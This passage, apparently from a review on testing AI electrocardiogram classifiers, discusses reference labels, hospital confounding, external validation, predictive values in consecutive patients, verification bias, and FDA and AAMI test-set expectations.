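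*Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms* shows how much a result can change when the labels improve. The team first scored its commercial program, the one whose PPV is given earlier, against labels from the 2017 PhysioNet Challenge. Cardiologists then reviewed the recordings where the program and the labels disagreed, and the team scored the program again.

| | Original labels | After review |
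|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| PPV | 75.2% | 78.0% |

These figures imply that the program disagreed with the original labels on about 335 of the 8,528 recordings, and that the reviewers agreed with the program on about 27 of those. The reviewers therefore considered most of its apparent errors to be real.

The cardiologists' review could hardly have lowered the program's score. Apart from a few illustrative examples, they looked only at recordings where the program and the labels disagreed, so they could not find cases that both had got wrong. Seven of the eight authors founded the company that makes the program or work for it. A fairer check would add a random sample of the recordings on which the program and the labels agreed, and would hide the program's answers from the reviewers. The true labels are also uncertain because the reviewers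 had only one ECG lead, and according to the paper, cardiologists often disagree about atrial fibrillation on such recordings.

A panel of cardiologists gives a stronger reference but costs more. To test ECGFounder, Li and colleagues had three cardiologists label 523 recent ECGs from the same source as the training data, one per patient, and removed any label the three could not agree on. Four other cardiologists then read the same ECGs. The average F1 over 20 types of finding was 0.677 for the network and 0.640 for the four cardiologists. The network's interval runs from 0.480 to 0.802, so this is weak evidence that it outperforms them. The cardiologists' low score also suggests that labels from any one of them would have been a poor reference for many of these findings.

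### Networks that recognise the hospital

An early study of chest X-rays showed that a network can learn to recognise which hospital an image comes from. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) describes networks trained to detect pneumonia using X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the test images from both places.

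The pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined. Ranking the same images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, the network's AUC was 0.815. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

An ECG also contains information about its source. Leinonen and colleagues trained a network to identify which of five sources an ECG came from, using the trace and the patient's age and sex. It was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest source. A network given only the diagnoses was right 62.5% of the time, so most of this information is in the recording itself. This does not prove that arrhythmia classifiers use the information.

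Ordinary cross-validation would give a higher score to a classifier that relied on features specific to each hospital, because it divides the pooled data at random and every hospital appears in both training and testing. The alternative is to leave out one whole hospital at a time, train the model on the others, and test it on the one left out.

Leinonen and colleagues compared the two methods on their five sources, setting each source aside in turn as the "new hospital". They estimated the AUC from the other four sources by each method, then trained a final model on all four and measured its real AUC at the new hospital. The table gives the average error in the estimated macro-averaged AUC, where a positive number means that the estimate was too high.

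| Model | Random parts | One hospital left out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 |
| Boosted decision trees | +0.068 | +0.004 |

Leaving out whole hospitals removed nearly all the bias. The transformer's estimate was slightly too low, perhaps because each trial model learned from three sources and the final one from four. But an estimate that is right on average can still be far off for one hospital. With a hospital left out, the typical error was 0.137 for the residual network, not much better than the 0.159 with random splits, and between 0.03 and 0.05 for the other three models. Five sources are too few to draw further conclusions, and three of them are Chinese and supply over 70% of the recordings.

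A developer with data from only one hospital cannot use this method. When Leinonen and colleagues trained the residual network on a single source, ordinary cross-validation overestimated its AUC at the other sources by an average of 0.013 for Georgia to 0.071 for Shandong.

### Recent models tested on many outside datasets

The newest networks train on millions of ECGs and seem to transfer better to other hospitals. ECGFounder trained on about 7.5 million recordings, mostly from the United States. On the Brazilian set of 827 ECGs that Ribeiro and colleagues built, its average AUC for the six rhythm and conduction disorders was 0.981. Ribeiro's network, which had trained on ECGs from the same Brazilian service, had an average of 0.980.

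The outside model matched the local one, which is a good sign because a local model shows roughly what is achievable on a test set. However, these six disorders are fairly easy to recognise, and careful cardiologists labelled the recordings. On PTB-XL, which covers a wider range of findings, ECGFounder's average AUC was 0.924. A single-lead version had an AUC of 0.957 for atrial fibrillation on recordings from a hand-held device, although it was trained on leads from hospital ECGs.

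In *DeepArrhythmia*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) evaluate a classifier of individual heartbeats on four collections, including the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database. They divide the patients in each collection into training and test groups and choose a separate confidence threshold for each collection. Each result therefore measures performance on new patients from a source used in training, not on patients from a new source.

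The DeepECG networks have had one of the largest external tests so far, on 881,403 ECGs from 11 datasets. For the network trained only on labelled ECGs, the AUC over all 77 findings was 0.992 in Montreal, 0.980 on the four public datasets and 0.983 at seven other hospitals. Although these drops are small, the share of positive-negative pairs ranked in the wrong order more than doubled, from 0.8% in Montreal to 2.0% on the public datasets. These AUCs are also micro averages, which pool all the findings, so a model can score higher by rating common findings as more likely than rare ones. For heart attack and poor blood supply to the heart, the AUC fell from 0.984 in Montreal to 0.867 on the public datasets. For rhythm disorders, it stayed above 0.92 everywhere.

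Two features of this test make it less independent. The second DeepECG network first trained on unlabelled recordings, 558,464 of which came from the same Boston hospital as one of the "external" datasets. This probably made little difference, because the first network did almost as well without training on the Boston recordings. A language model produced the reference diagnoses for the seven other hospitals by converting written reports into the 77 labels. It was very accurate on reports from Montreal and two public collections, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy on those from the seven hospitals.

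DeepECG's developers also compared their two networks with ECGFounder and ECG-FM at predicting whether a patient in normal rhythm would develop atrial fibrillation within five years, a different task from naming the rhythm. After further training on the same Montreal data, all four networks had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.74 on Montreal patients. On the Boston recordings, the two DeepECG networks had AUCs of 0.715 and 0.711, and the other two had 0.62 and 0.573. The developers may have tuned their own networks more carefully than the others. Still, a Boston hospital choosing among the four by their Montreal results would have had no reason to prefer any of them.

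## Results in consecutive patients

A buyer also needs to know how a classifier performs on patients in the proportions in which they arrive. Some tests described as real-world measure this with a random sample of all patients from a period, which is as good as a consecutive sample. Others don't, because they include only patients who happened to have had the reference test, and those patients are usually sicker.

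The review *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction* reports higher performance on benchmark collections than in larger clinical cohorts, citing accuracies above 95% for the benchmarks and a mean F1 of 0.887 for one network in the cohorts. But these figures come from different programs and use different measures, so the gap may not come from the test sets. A cleaner comparison would test one program on a curated set and a consecutive set from the same hospital, with the same kind of reference diagnosis.

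### Two-week recordings from American clinics

The test of DeepRhythmAI in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* comes close to using a consecutive sample of patients monitored for arrhythmias. The researchers randomly selected 14,606 patients from 166 clinics. American doctors had sent them for monitoring between 2016 and 2019, most often for palpitations, fainting, dizziness or possible atrial fibrillation. A technician had already read each recording during ordinary care with the help of an older program, and the researchers then ran DeepRhythmAI on the same raw signal.

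Cardiologists could not read all 211,010 days of ECG, so a script selected 34-second strips for review. For each arrhythmia, it searched recordings at random for strips in which the program, the technician or both had marked that arrhythmia. It took at most one strip per reader, arrhythmia and patient, and stopped at 500 strips for each of five critical arrhythmias and 250 for each less serious one. Panels of three, mostly cardiologists, then labelled 5,235 strips beat by beat without knowing why each had been selected.

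Dividing the confirmed findings in this sample by the number of recordings searched gives a rate per patient. For example, if the script searched 3,000 recordings to fill its quota for atrial fibrillation, and the panels confirmed the program's finding in 375 patients, the rate would be 125 per 1,000 patients. The denominator differs between arrhythmias because the script had to search more recordings for the rare ones. Five full quotas would have made 2,500 critical strips, but the script found only 2,240, so it must have searched all 14,606 recordings for at least one arrhythmia.

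A patient counts as missed if one reader overlooked every episode of an arrhythmia in the recording and the other found at least one that the panel confirmed. By this count the program missed 3.2 diagnoses per 1,000 patients and the technicians 44.3, which gives the sensitivities of 98.6% and 80.3% above. Finding a patient is easier than finding every episode, because a program that caught each episode only half the time would still find 97% of the patients who had five episodes. The researchers therefore warn against comparing their sensitivities with those from studies of selected strips.

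The technicians did worse on longer recordings. They were 7.8 times as likely as the program to miss a diagnosis in recordings of one or two days, and 17.9 times as likely in recordings of eight days or more.

The count leaves out arrhythmias that both the program and the technicians missed. If their errors were unrelated, there would be few of these. The two had about 181 diagnoses per 1,000 patients in common, so the expected number that both missed is 44.3 × 3.2 / 181, or about 0.8 per 1,000. But faint or noisy episodes are hard for both, so the true number could be higher. If both had missed the same 10 per 1,000, the program's sensitivity would be about 94% and the technicians' 77%.

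As the researchers point out, diagnoses missed by both the technicians and the program would not change which was more sensitive, but they would greatly reduce the program's advantage. With 10 shared misses per 1,000, the technicians would miss about 4 times as many diagnoses as the program, instead of 14 times as many. Checking for shared misses would take a lot of cardiologists' time. Even if they read 300 random unmarked recordings from start to finish and found none, they could conclude only that the rate is probably below 10 per 1,000.

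The table gives results for the five critical arrhythmias. Supraventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles and can be fatal.

| Arrhythmia | Missed per 1,000 patients: program / technicians | False alarms per 1,000 patients: program / technicians | PPV: program / technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 1.1 / 12.0 | 26.7 / 14.3 | 82% / 89% |
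| Supraventricular tachycardia, 30 seconds or more | 1.6 / 20.6 | 24.1 / 18.1 | 71% / 66% |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 0.0 / 5.6 | 15.4 / 2.1 | 66% / 91% |
| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 seconds or more | 0.1 / 2.5 | 17.7 / 2.2 | 27% / 68% |
| Third-degree atrioventricular block | 0.3 / 3.8 | 7.0 / 1.3 | 51% / 76% |

The program's specificity for ventricular tachycardia was 98.2%, but fewer than 7 patients in 1,000 had the rhythm, so nearly three in four of the program's findings of it were wrong. Compared with the technicians, the program raised about six extra false alarms for each extra patient it found with ventricular tachycardia, and about one for each extra patient with atrial fibrillation. Six is acceptable for a rhythm that can kill, provided that a doctor looks at the strip before acting on it.

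The total workload is less certain. The false alarms in the table add up to 91 per 1,000 patients for the program and 38 for the technicians, or 63 and 23 if a finding does not count as false when the panel saw a different critical arrhythmia or second-degree block. The program's 63 per 1,000 is about one in 16 patients, but the researchers conclude from its median of 12 false positives per 1,000 days that a false alarm occurs about once in every 6 recordings. That median may not describe the average recording, because the middle half of the values runs from 6 to 74. The panels also saw at most one strip per reader for each arrhythmia in a patient, so the study cannot show how many false alarms a single patient might set off in two weeks.

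Medicalgorithmics makes both the program and the recorder, and its current and former employees wrote the script that chose the strips. None of them sat on the steering committee. The results apply to the company's two-lead recorder, and a hospital that uses single-lead patches would need its own test.

### What a PPV counts

The PPVs above count patients. Other studies count episodes or hours, and the same program can then appear much better.

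Sedha, Lipponen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Long-Term Ambulatory Electrocardiography*, tested a detector on 1,039 recordings of 24 to 48 hours from 1,010 patients at Kuopio University Hospital in Finland, made between October 2021 and March 2022. Specialists had reviewed the recordings in ordinary care, and researchers then checked every segment of atrial fibrillation or flutter second by second. These rhythms were present in 142 recordings (13.7%). The detector correctly identified at least one 30-second segment in all 142 and raised a false alarm in 11 of the other 897, giving a specificity of 98.8% and a PPV of 92.8%.

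The PPV was 99.96% when counted by hours. The program wrongly labelled only 1.1 hours as fibrillation or flutter, but those hours came from 11 patients, and a doctor would have to consider each of them. The count by patient is more relevant to a clinic that wants to know how many people it will call back unnecessarily.

Sedha and colleagues note that PPV would be lower in screening, where prevalence may be only 1%. Assuming the same sensitivity and specificity, Bayes' rule gives a PPV of about 45% at that prevalence, with a range of 32% to 59% from the uncertainty in specificity alone. Nine of the 11 false alarms came from patients with other rhythm disturbances, such as frequent ectopic beats or first- or second-degree block, so the actual PPV would also depend on how common those are among the people screened.

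The difference between the ways of counting is even larger for an implanted heart monitor. *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor* (Birgersdotter-Green, Ojeda and colleagues, 2025) compared the monitor with a Holter recorder that each patient wore for up to seven days. An independent laboratory read the Holter recordings without seeing the monitor's results. The monitor reported 1,256 episodes of atrial fibrillation, of which 252 were false. An AI program then reviewed all the reported episodes.

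| PPV calculated over | Monitor alone | After AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of fibrillation | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Episodes | 79.9% | 93.6% |
| Patients | 70.9% | 78.0% |

The AI program removed 183 of the 252 false episodes, but many of them came from the same few patients, so the number of patients with a false alarm fell only from 16 to 11. The program kept every true episode the monitor had reported, giving a sensitivity of 100% for those episodes. It had no access to the rest of the signal, so it could not recover episodes the monitor had missed. All 135 patients already had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation that drugs had failed to control, and 39 had an episode during the Holter recording. The PPV would be lower in people without a known arrhythmia.

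### Sorting ECGs by urgency in Utrecht

DELTAnet sorts 12-lead ECGs by how soon a cardiologist should see them, into normal, abnormal but not acute, subacute and acute. This is a wider task than naming the rhythm, because the classes cover signs of poor blood supply to the heart as well as rhythm disorders. Researchers from the group that developed the program, at University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands, tested it on every eligible adult who had an ECG outside the cardiology department in October 2019. The patients came from the emergency room, non-cardiology wards and outpatient clinics, and preoperative screening. The team took the first ECG from each of 1,061 patients and excluded 48 for poor quality. Doctors did not see the program's output, so it could not influence their diagnoses.

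The same group had earlier tested DELTAnet on 984 ECGs that a panel of heart rhythm specialists had labelled. In consecutive patients, the mean AUC over pairs of classes was higher than in that test (0.96 versus 0.93), as was sensitivity for the acute class (96% versus 79%), and specificity was no lower.

The reference diagnosis also changed, so this does not show that consecutive patients are easier to classify. The earlier panel had only the ECG and labelled many suspicious traces as acute. The later study used the patient's final clinical diagnosis, which took account of blood tests, earlier ECGs and scans of the coronary arteries. Many suspicious traces turned out to be harmless, so they no longer counted as acute cases the program had missed.

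The new sensitivity is also based on few patients. Judging from the published percentages, 23 of the 1,013 had an acute condition and DELTAnet recognised 22 of them. The 95% interval is about 79% to 99%, so it reaches down to the earlier result. The program also labelled 60 other ECGs as acute, so its PPV for that class was 27%. Most of these false alarms involved a shift in the part of the trace after the QRS complex, which can indicate a heart attack but also has other causes. A few involved atrial fibrillation that did not need urgent treatment.

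The fairest comparison in the study is between DELTAnet and the rule-based program built into the hospital's ECG machines, because both were tested on the same patients. DELTAnet had a mean AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.78 for the rule-based program. Differences in patients or reference diagnoses cannot explain that gap. However, the rule-based program's statements were not designed for these four classes, so the researchers had to translate them.

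### Predictive values for weak heart function

The largest set of predictive values from ordinary hospital patients is for low ejection fraction, in which the left ventricle pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. This is not an arrhythmia, but rarity affects the predictive values in the same way. Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested a finished program at four American hospitals that had supplied none of its original training data. Each hospital extracted records of adults who had an ECG and an echocardiogram within 30 days of each other, and the echocardiogram provided the reference diagnosis.

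Among 13,960 patients with a usable ECG, 1,096 (7.9%) had a low ejection fraction. Sensitivity was 84.5%, specificity 83.6% and AUC 0.92. The PPV was 30.5%, so about 70% of the patients whom the program flagged did not have the condition. The NPV was 98.4%, but this is high largely because 92.1% of all patients did not have the condition. The program cleared 78% of patients, and about 1 in 64 of them had a low ejection fraction, compared with 1 in 13 overall.

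The program could not process another 2,040 of the 16,000 records, in most cases because of a filter setting on the ECG machine. Counting all of them as errors lowers sensitivity to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%. That is a worst case, but a hospital whose machines use that filter setting would get no answer for those patients.

These consecutive patients from the echocardiography department do not represent everyone who has an ECG. A doctor had already decided that each of them needed a heart scan, and 24% had a history of heart failure. If 2% of the people screened had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 9%.

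The outpatient PPVs of 4.9% and 6.9% quoted earlier from Lin and colleagues come from 7,645 people with no history of heart failure and no earlier echocardiogram. The 6.9% is from the hospital where the developers built the model, and the 4.9% is from outside it. Specificity was about 94% in both settings, higher than in the four American hospitals. The PPVs were low because prevalence was low, at about 0.5% based on the published figures.

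Prevalence also explains the lower end of the PPV range that Lin and colleagues give for other groups, 32.0% to 83.3%. The 32.0% comes from a study of 6,008 patients, about 7% of whom had the condition. Prevalence does not explain the 83.3%, which comes from 100 women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. The figures imply that five of them had the condition, a lower share than in the larger study. The program flagged six women, five of whom had the condition. The 95% interval for that PPV runs from 44% to 97%, so it is weak evidence for what any clinic should expect.

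### Searching for hidden atrial fibrillation

The next studies concern a separate task, predicting atrial fibrillation from a normal-rhythm ECG. *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Sinus-Rhythm Electrocardiograms* (Pantelidis, Vythoulkas-Biotis and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers scored the routine ECGs of more than 669,000 patients. They then enrolled 1,003 older adults with a raised risk of stroke and no known atrial fibrillation, and offered them up to 30 days of continuous monitoring.

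*How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* reports that monitoring found fibrillation in 48 of the 633 people the program had rated high-risk (7.6%) and in 6 of the 370 it had rated low-risk (1.6%). These yields are the share of monitored people in whom a month of monitoring detected an episode. They do not measure how accurately the program recognises fibrillation on an ECG, because none of the ECGs showed any. The other 92.4% of high-risk people had no episode that month, but some may have had one the month before. Longer monitoring would raise both yields without any change in the program, and younger or healthier participants would probably lower them.

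Lin and colleagues list a sensitivity of 88.9% (48 of 54), calculated from the same counts, and a specificity of 38.4%. Both depend on how many people from each risk group the trial enrolled. With four low-risk people for every high-risk person, the same two yields would have given a sensitivity of about 54% and a specificity of about 81%.

A clinic would have to monitor about 13 people the program rated high-risk to find one case, compared with about 62 it rated low-risk. Across everyone in the trial, it took about 19 people per case. Monitoring only the high-risk group would have used roughly a third fewer monitors but missed 6 of the 54 cases.

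The trial also compared its participants with similar patients who had received usual care. Over about ten months, doctors diagnosed fibrillation in 10.6% of the monitored high-risk group and 3.6% of its comparison group. In the low-risk group the figures were 2.4% and 0.9%, a difference that chance could explain. Monitoring roughly tripled the rate of diagnosis in both groups, as one would expect from a closer search. The program identified the people in whom monitoring found more additional cases, with 7 extra diagnoses per 100 people in the high-risk group compared with 1.5 in the low-risk group.

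Pantelidis and colleagues caution that the trial did not randomly assign patients to monitoring and did not measure strokes or deaths. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* uses the term "risk enrichment" for this kind of evidence. The term fits because the program raises the share of cases in the group that goes on to have the real test.

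### Reference tests for flagged patients only

In many studies in ordinary care, the patients who get the reference test are mainly those the program has flagged. This selective verification can badly distort sensitivity and specificity without affecting PPV.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have intermittent atrial fibrillation, and a program flags 40 of them and 190 of the other 950. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. All 230 flagged patients wear a monitor, but only one in ten of the 770 unflagged patients does.

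| | Everyone monitored | Only a tenth of unflagged patients monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Fibrillation, flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Fibrillation, not flagged | 10 | 1 |
| No fibrillation, flagged | 190 | 190 |
| No fibrillation, not flagged | 760 | 76 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 98% |
| Specificity | 80% | 29% |
| PPV | 17% | 17% |

If nobody monitors the unflagged patients, the study can report only a PPV and cannot estimate how many cases the program missed. Lin and colleagues list two examples, neither about arrhythmia. In one, 71.1% of 343 flagged patients who had an echocardiogram turned out to have a low ejection fraction. In the other, 7.8% of 217 flagged patients had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy.

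The simplest remedy is to test everyone. A Japanese study of hidden atrial fibrillation, *AI‐ECG for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, monitored all 362 participants for seven days, whatever the program had predicted, and found 11 new cases (3.0%). The odds of fibrillation were 9.4 times as high in people the program had not rated low-risk as in those it had, but with only 11 cases the confidence interval runs from 2 to 44. The group not rated low-risk also included people the program could not rate because their ECG was not in normal rhythm. Without them, the odds ratio was 4.9, and the difference could be due to chance.

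Testing everyone is too expensive when cases are rare, so studies usually test only a random sample of the unflagged patients. In NORSCREEN, a Norwegian screening trial in people aged 65 and over, cardiologists reviewed every recording that the program marked as fibrillation, while a trained nurse screened the rest and asked a cardiologist when in doubt. *Interrater agreement in atrial fibrillation diagnosis using one-week single-lead patch ECG monitoring* describes a second reading, by experienced cardiologists, of the first 200 recordings classified as fibrillation and 200 random ones classified as normal.

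A sample of 200 recordings is large enough to find a common error but can miss a rare one. If the cardiologists found no fibrillation in 200 such recordings, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. In a group where the first reading finds 30 cases per 1,000 people, there could then be another 15 cases, and the sensitivity could be as low as 67%.

*AI-ECG Risk Stratification for Atrial Fibrillation* (Matsuo, Sobue and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial ECG machine on outpatients at two Japanese hospitals. The machine estimates the risk of atrial fibrillation from a normal-rhythm ECG. The reference was a previous diagnosis, so anyone with undetected fibrillation counted as healthy. The machine's AUC was 0.64 at one hospital and 0.69 at the other, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 for a standard stroke-risk score based on age, sex and medical history.

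Undetected cases may have lowered the machine's figures, since a correct warning about such a patient would count as an error. The team also excluded 171 of the 836 patients they screened, including 45 who had had catheter ablation, a common treatment for fibrillation, and 39 with pacemakers. The remaining patients therefore differed somewhat from those who had come to the clinic.

### Rare rhythms and single hospitals

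Consecutive samples contain few patients with rare rhythms, even when the recordings are long. In the DeepRhythmAI study, about 8 patients in 1,000 had third-degree block at some point in two weeks. Collecting 100 such patients would take about 13,000 recordings of that length. The Finnish test set contained no third-degree block among the 915 recordings with a cardiologist's statement on other arrhythmias. The reported sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 98.8% therefore do not show how that program classifies third-degree block.

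Third-degree block can also hide fibrillation, as a pacemaker can, by making the heartbeat regular. Sedha and colleagues excluded patients with pacemakers and acknowledge that this may have raised the specificity they measured.

In nine of their recordings, the program found less than 90% of the hours of fibrillation or flutter, and in five of those it found less than half. All nine showed flutter, mostly with the ventricles responding to every second atrial wave, which produces a regular rhythm that is easy to mistake for a normal one. The program still found at least one segment in each, so sensitivity by recording stayed at 100% despite the missed hours. It might miss a patient who had only a short spell of this kind of flutter, and a consecutive set with only a few such patients could not measure how often that happens.

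Most of these studies also took place where the developers worked. The Finnish program was trained on earlier recordings from 4,346 patients at the same hospital, so its test is a temporal validation. The Utrecht study covered one month at one hospital with one model of ECG machine. Lin and colleagues observe that most prospective studies of AI on ECGs have taken place at the hospital that developed the program. A consecutive sample from such a hospital has a realistic mix of patients, but it cannot be used to measure how much performance would change with another hospital's machines and labelling practices.

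The DeepRhythmAI study suggests a way to get both a realistic mix and enough rare cases. Its patients were a random sample from many clinics, but its strips were enriched for rare cases, so the researchers weighted the results to match the clinics' own patients. Other developers could do the same, but they would have to run the classifier on many more recordings than cardiologists read.

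## What regulators and reporting standards ask of a test set

A company that wants to sell an arrhythmia classifier has to show test results to a regulator, whose rules influence which recordings go into the test set. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most ECG programs reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If no suitable predecessor exists, the company can request a De Novo classification, in which the FDA creates a new device type and writes rules for later products of that type.

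A 510(k) clearance is based on a comparison with an older product. Under FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI device can be equivalent to a non-AI device with the same intended use if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. No single minimum sensitivity or specificity applies to all ECG programs.

The company's statement of intended use determines which recordings the test set should represent, so a narrower statement justifies a narrower test set. For example, a company that excludes patients with pacemakers from the intended use does not need to test on them, although a hospital may still run the program on their ECGs by mistake.

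### The EC57 standard for rhythm programs

The usual laboratory test follows EC57, a standard from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). It uses public databases, such as MIT-BIH, in which experts have marked the beats and rhythms, so different programs can run on the same recordings. AAMI's *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement* (2012, reaffirmed 2020) emphasises presenting results record by record. The abstract of an earlier edition, *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST-segment measurement algorithms* (1998), describes beat-by-beat comparison, which measures how well a program detects QRS complexes and ectopic beats, and run-by-run comparison, which measures how well it detects several ectopic beats in a row.

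Record-by-record results matter because a few recordings can supply most of the beats. Suppose one recording has 900 ectopic beats and nine others have 10 each. A program that finds 890 of the 900 and 5 of the 10 in each of the others has a pooled sensitivity of 94% but an average sensitivity per recording of 55%.

EC57 makes programs comparable, but results on small, selected databases like MIT-BIH cannot show how well a program would perform in its intended-use population, so companies also need a clinical test set.

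### FDA's wording on sites and subgroups

The 2025 document is FDA's fullest statement on test data for AI devices, but it is a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. Even the final version will only make recommendations, and companies may take other approaches.

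The FDA has binding rules for a related device type, "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software" (21 CFR 870.2380), which suggests that a patient may have a heart condition and needs further tests. The agency created this type when it authorised a program for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, and set out the rules in *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*.

| | Draft guidance for all AI devices | Rules for notification software |
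|---|---|---|
| Status | Recommendations, not final | Binding |
| Test sites | "At least three geographically diverse US clinical sites" may be appropriate | At least three geographically diverse sites |
| Independence | Test data should generally come from sites that supplied no development data | Test sites must be separate from training sites |
| Representativeness | Validation data should sufficiently represent the intended-use population | Real-world data from a representative patient population |
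| Subgroup results | Sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site, equipment | Site, relevant demographic groups, recording system |
| Subgroup size | Reasonable numbers, with full statistical power only for specific claims | Enough cases to characterise performance and its confidence interval |

The notification rules do not apply to arrhythmia classifiers, because FDA states that the device type they cover is not intended to identify or detect arrhythmias. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380* lists 12 products of this type. One predicts the risk of atrial fibrillation and five look for weak heart function, but none identifies the rhythm on the recording. Programs that do so come under older categories, such as arrhythmia detectors and alarms, or ECG software for over-the-counter use, so the strictest wording on test sites does not apply to them.

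The requirement makes it harder for a company to test a classifier only at the sites where it was trained, but three sites are too few for a useful prediction interval, as the earlier example showed.

FDA also expects companies to fix the analysis plan in advance and keep the test data away from the developers. Success normally depends on the lower end of the confidence interval. Suppose a company sets a goal of more than 90% sensitivity and measures 95%. With 100 cases, the 95% interval starts at about 89% and the program fails. With 200 cases, it starts at 91% and the program passes. Collecting 200 cases of a rare rhythm from consecutive ECGs is usually impractical, so a goal like this encourages companies to enrich the test set. An easier set of cases would also help the program pass, so the agency wants to know the disease spectrum as well as the number of cases.

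### Hard cases, missing results and imperfect references

In its 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests in general, FDA addresses the spectrum effect, warning that leaving out difficult cases gives "an overly optimistic picture" of how a device performs in use. It recommends including the whole range of disease, other relevant illnesses and different demographic groups. It also says companies should account for every patient they planned to test, tested or left out, and give results as fractions as well as percentages. Readers can use the fractions to add excluded recordings back in, as in the earlier table for Apple's first ECG app.

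The 2025 draft applies the same concern to programs that reject poor recordings. The FDA gives the example of two skin-disease apps that use the same diagnostic model. The app that rejects more photographs may appear more accurate only because some of the photographs it rejected were hard to diagnose rather than poor in quality. The agency recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and recalculating the results with every rejected case counted as an error.

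If a company compares its program with something other than the best available method, such as another program, FDA's 2007 guidance recommends reporting "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. The arithmetic is the same, but the names differ because two programs can agree and both be wrong. FDA also accepts designs in which only some patients get the reference test, for example everyone on whom two methods disagree plus a random sample of those on whom they agree, as long as the analysis corrects for the sampling.

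### FDA's view of enriched samples

FDA guidance from 2022 on software that marks suspicious areas on medical images has the clearest wording on enrichment. It does not apply to ECG programs, but the statistical problem is similar. The FDA calls collecting consecutive cases from each site "an acceptable approach" and considers enrichment with abnormal cases "permissible" to keep studies efficient. It also encourages "stress testing", which adds difficult cases that are still within the intended use.

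The FDA requires companies that correct predictive values for enrichment to take the prevalence from outside the study. It advises against choosing cases according to how the program under test performs on them, and it discourages using the same test data repeatedly. It advises companies that want to reuse test data to draw cases at random from a growing database, limit how often they use each case, and show developers only summary results.

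### What one public summary reveals

The summary for Viz HCM shows these expectations in practice. The product detects signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy on a 12-lead ECG and is not an arrhythmia classifier. Viz.ai tested it on 3,196 ECGs from three Massachusetts hospitals, recorded between July 2017 and June 2022. Of these, 291 (9.1%) came from patients with the disease. Women made up 51.3% of the test set, and 42.6% of patients were over 65, compared with 33.4% in the training data.

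The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule to the counts in the summary, at the prevalence of 0.2% that FDA used.

| Hospital | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV at 0.2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigham and Women's, Boston | 73.9% (82 of 111) | 98.9% (957 of 968) | 12% |
| Massachusetts General, Boston | 70.1% (75 of 107) | 99.6% (974 of 978) | 26% |
| Salem | 57.5% (42 of 73) | 99.0% (949 of 959) | 10% |
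| **All three** | **68.4% (199 of 291)** | **99.1% (2,880 of 2,905)** | **14%** |

The PPV in the test set was 89%. Publishing the PPV at a realistic prevalence alongside the sensitivity is good practice, and it lets a hospital estimate its own PPV. The FDA accepted the low PPV because the disease is hard to diagnose and follow-up testing carries little risk. The differences between hospitals are partly due to chance, since they depend on only 4 false alarms at one hospital and 10 or 11 at the others.

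The program found 75.0% of the men with the disease and 61.2% of the women, a difference that the overall sensitivity does not show. Its AUC was slightly higher for women (0.979 against 0.971) and its specificity was higher for them too, so the gap in sensitivity comes at least partly from using one threshold for both sexes.

Other parts of the summary are weaker. Two of the hospitals are in Boston and the third is about 25 kilometres away, which is a narrow area for sites described as "geographically diverse". The company used diagnosis codes to sample patients, but the summary does not explain how it chose the 2,905 patients without the disease from everyone eligible. It also does not give the number of ECGs excluded for pacemakers or faulty leads. A second cardiologist checked 60 cases, but the summary does not report how often the two agreed. It mentions analyses by ECG machine, other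 ECG findings and other illnesses without giving their results.

The reference diagnosis may also have made the measured sensitivity too high. One cardiologist confirmed each case from the patient's chart and any available scans, using either the Cornell or the Sokolow-Lyon criteria, which identify thickened heart muscle from the voltages on an ECG. If the cardiologists relied heavily on these criteria, patients with the disease but a near-normal ECG may have been less likely to count as cases.

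### Standards for published studies

Three checklists cover papers that report such tests. STARD-AI (2025) extends STARD 2015, a 30-item checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Under the 2015 items, researchers report whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series, how severe the disease was in those who had it, and which other diagnoses the rest had. These items deal directly with enrichment and the spectrum effect. STARD-AI adds items on the datasets, the AI program and possible unfairness to particular groups.

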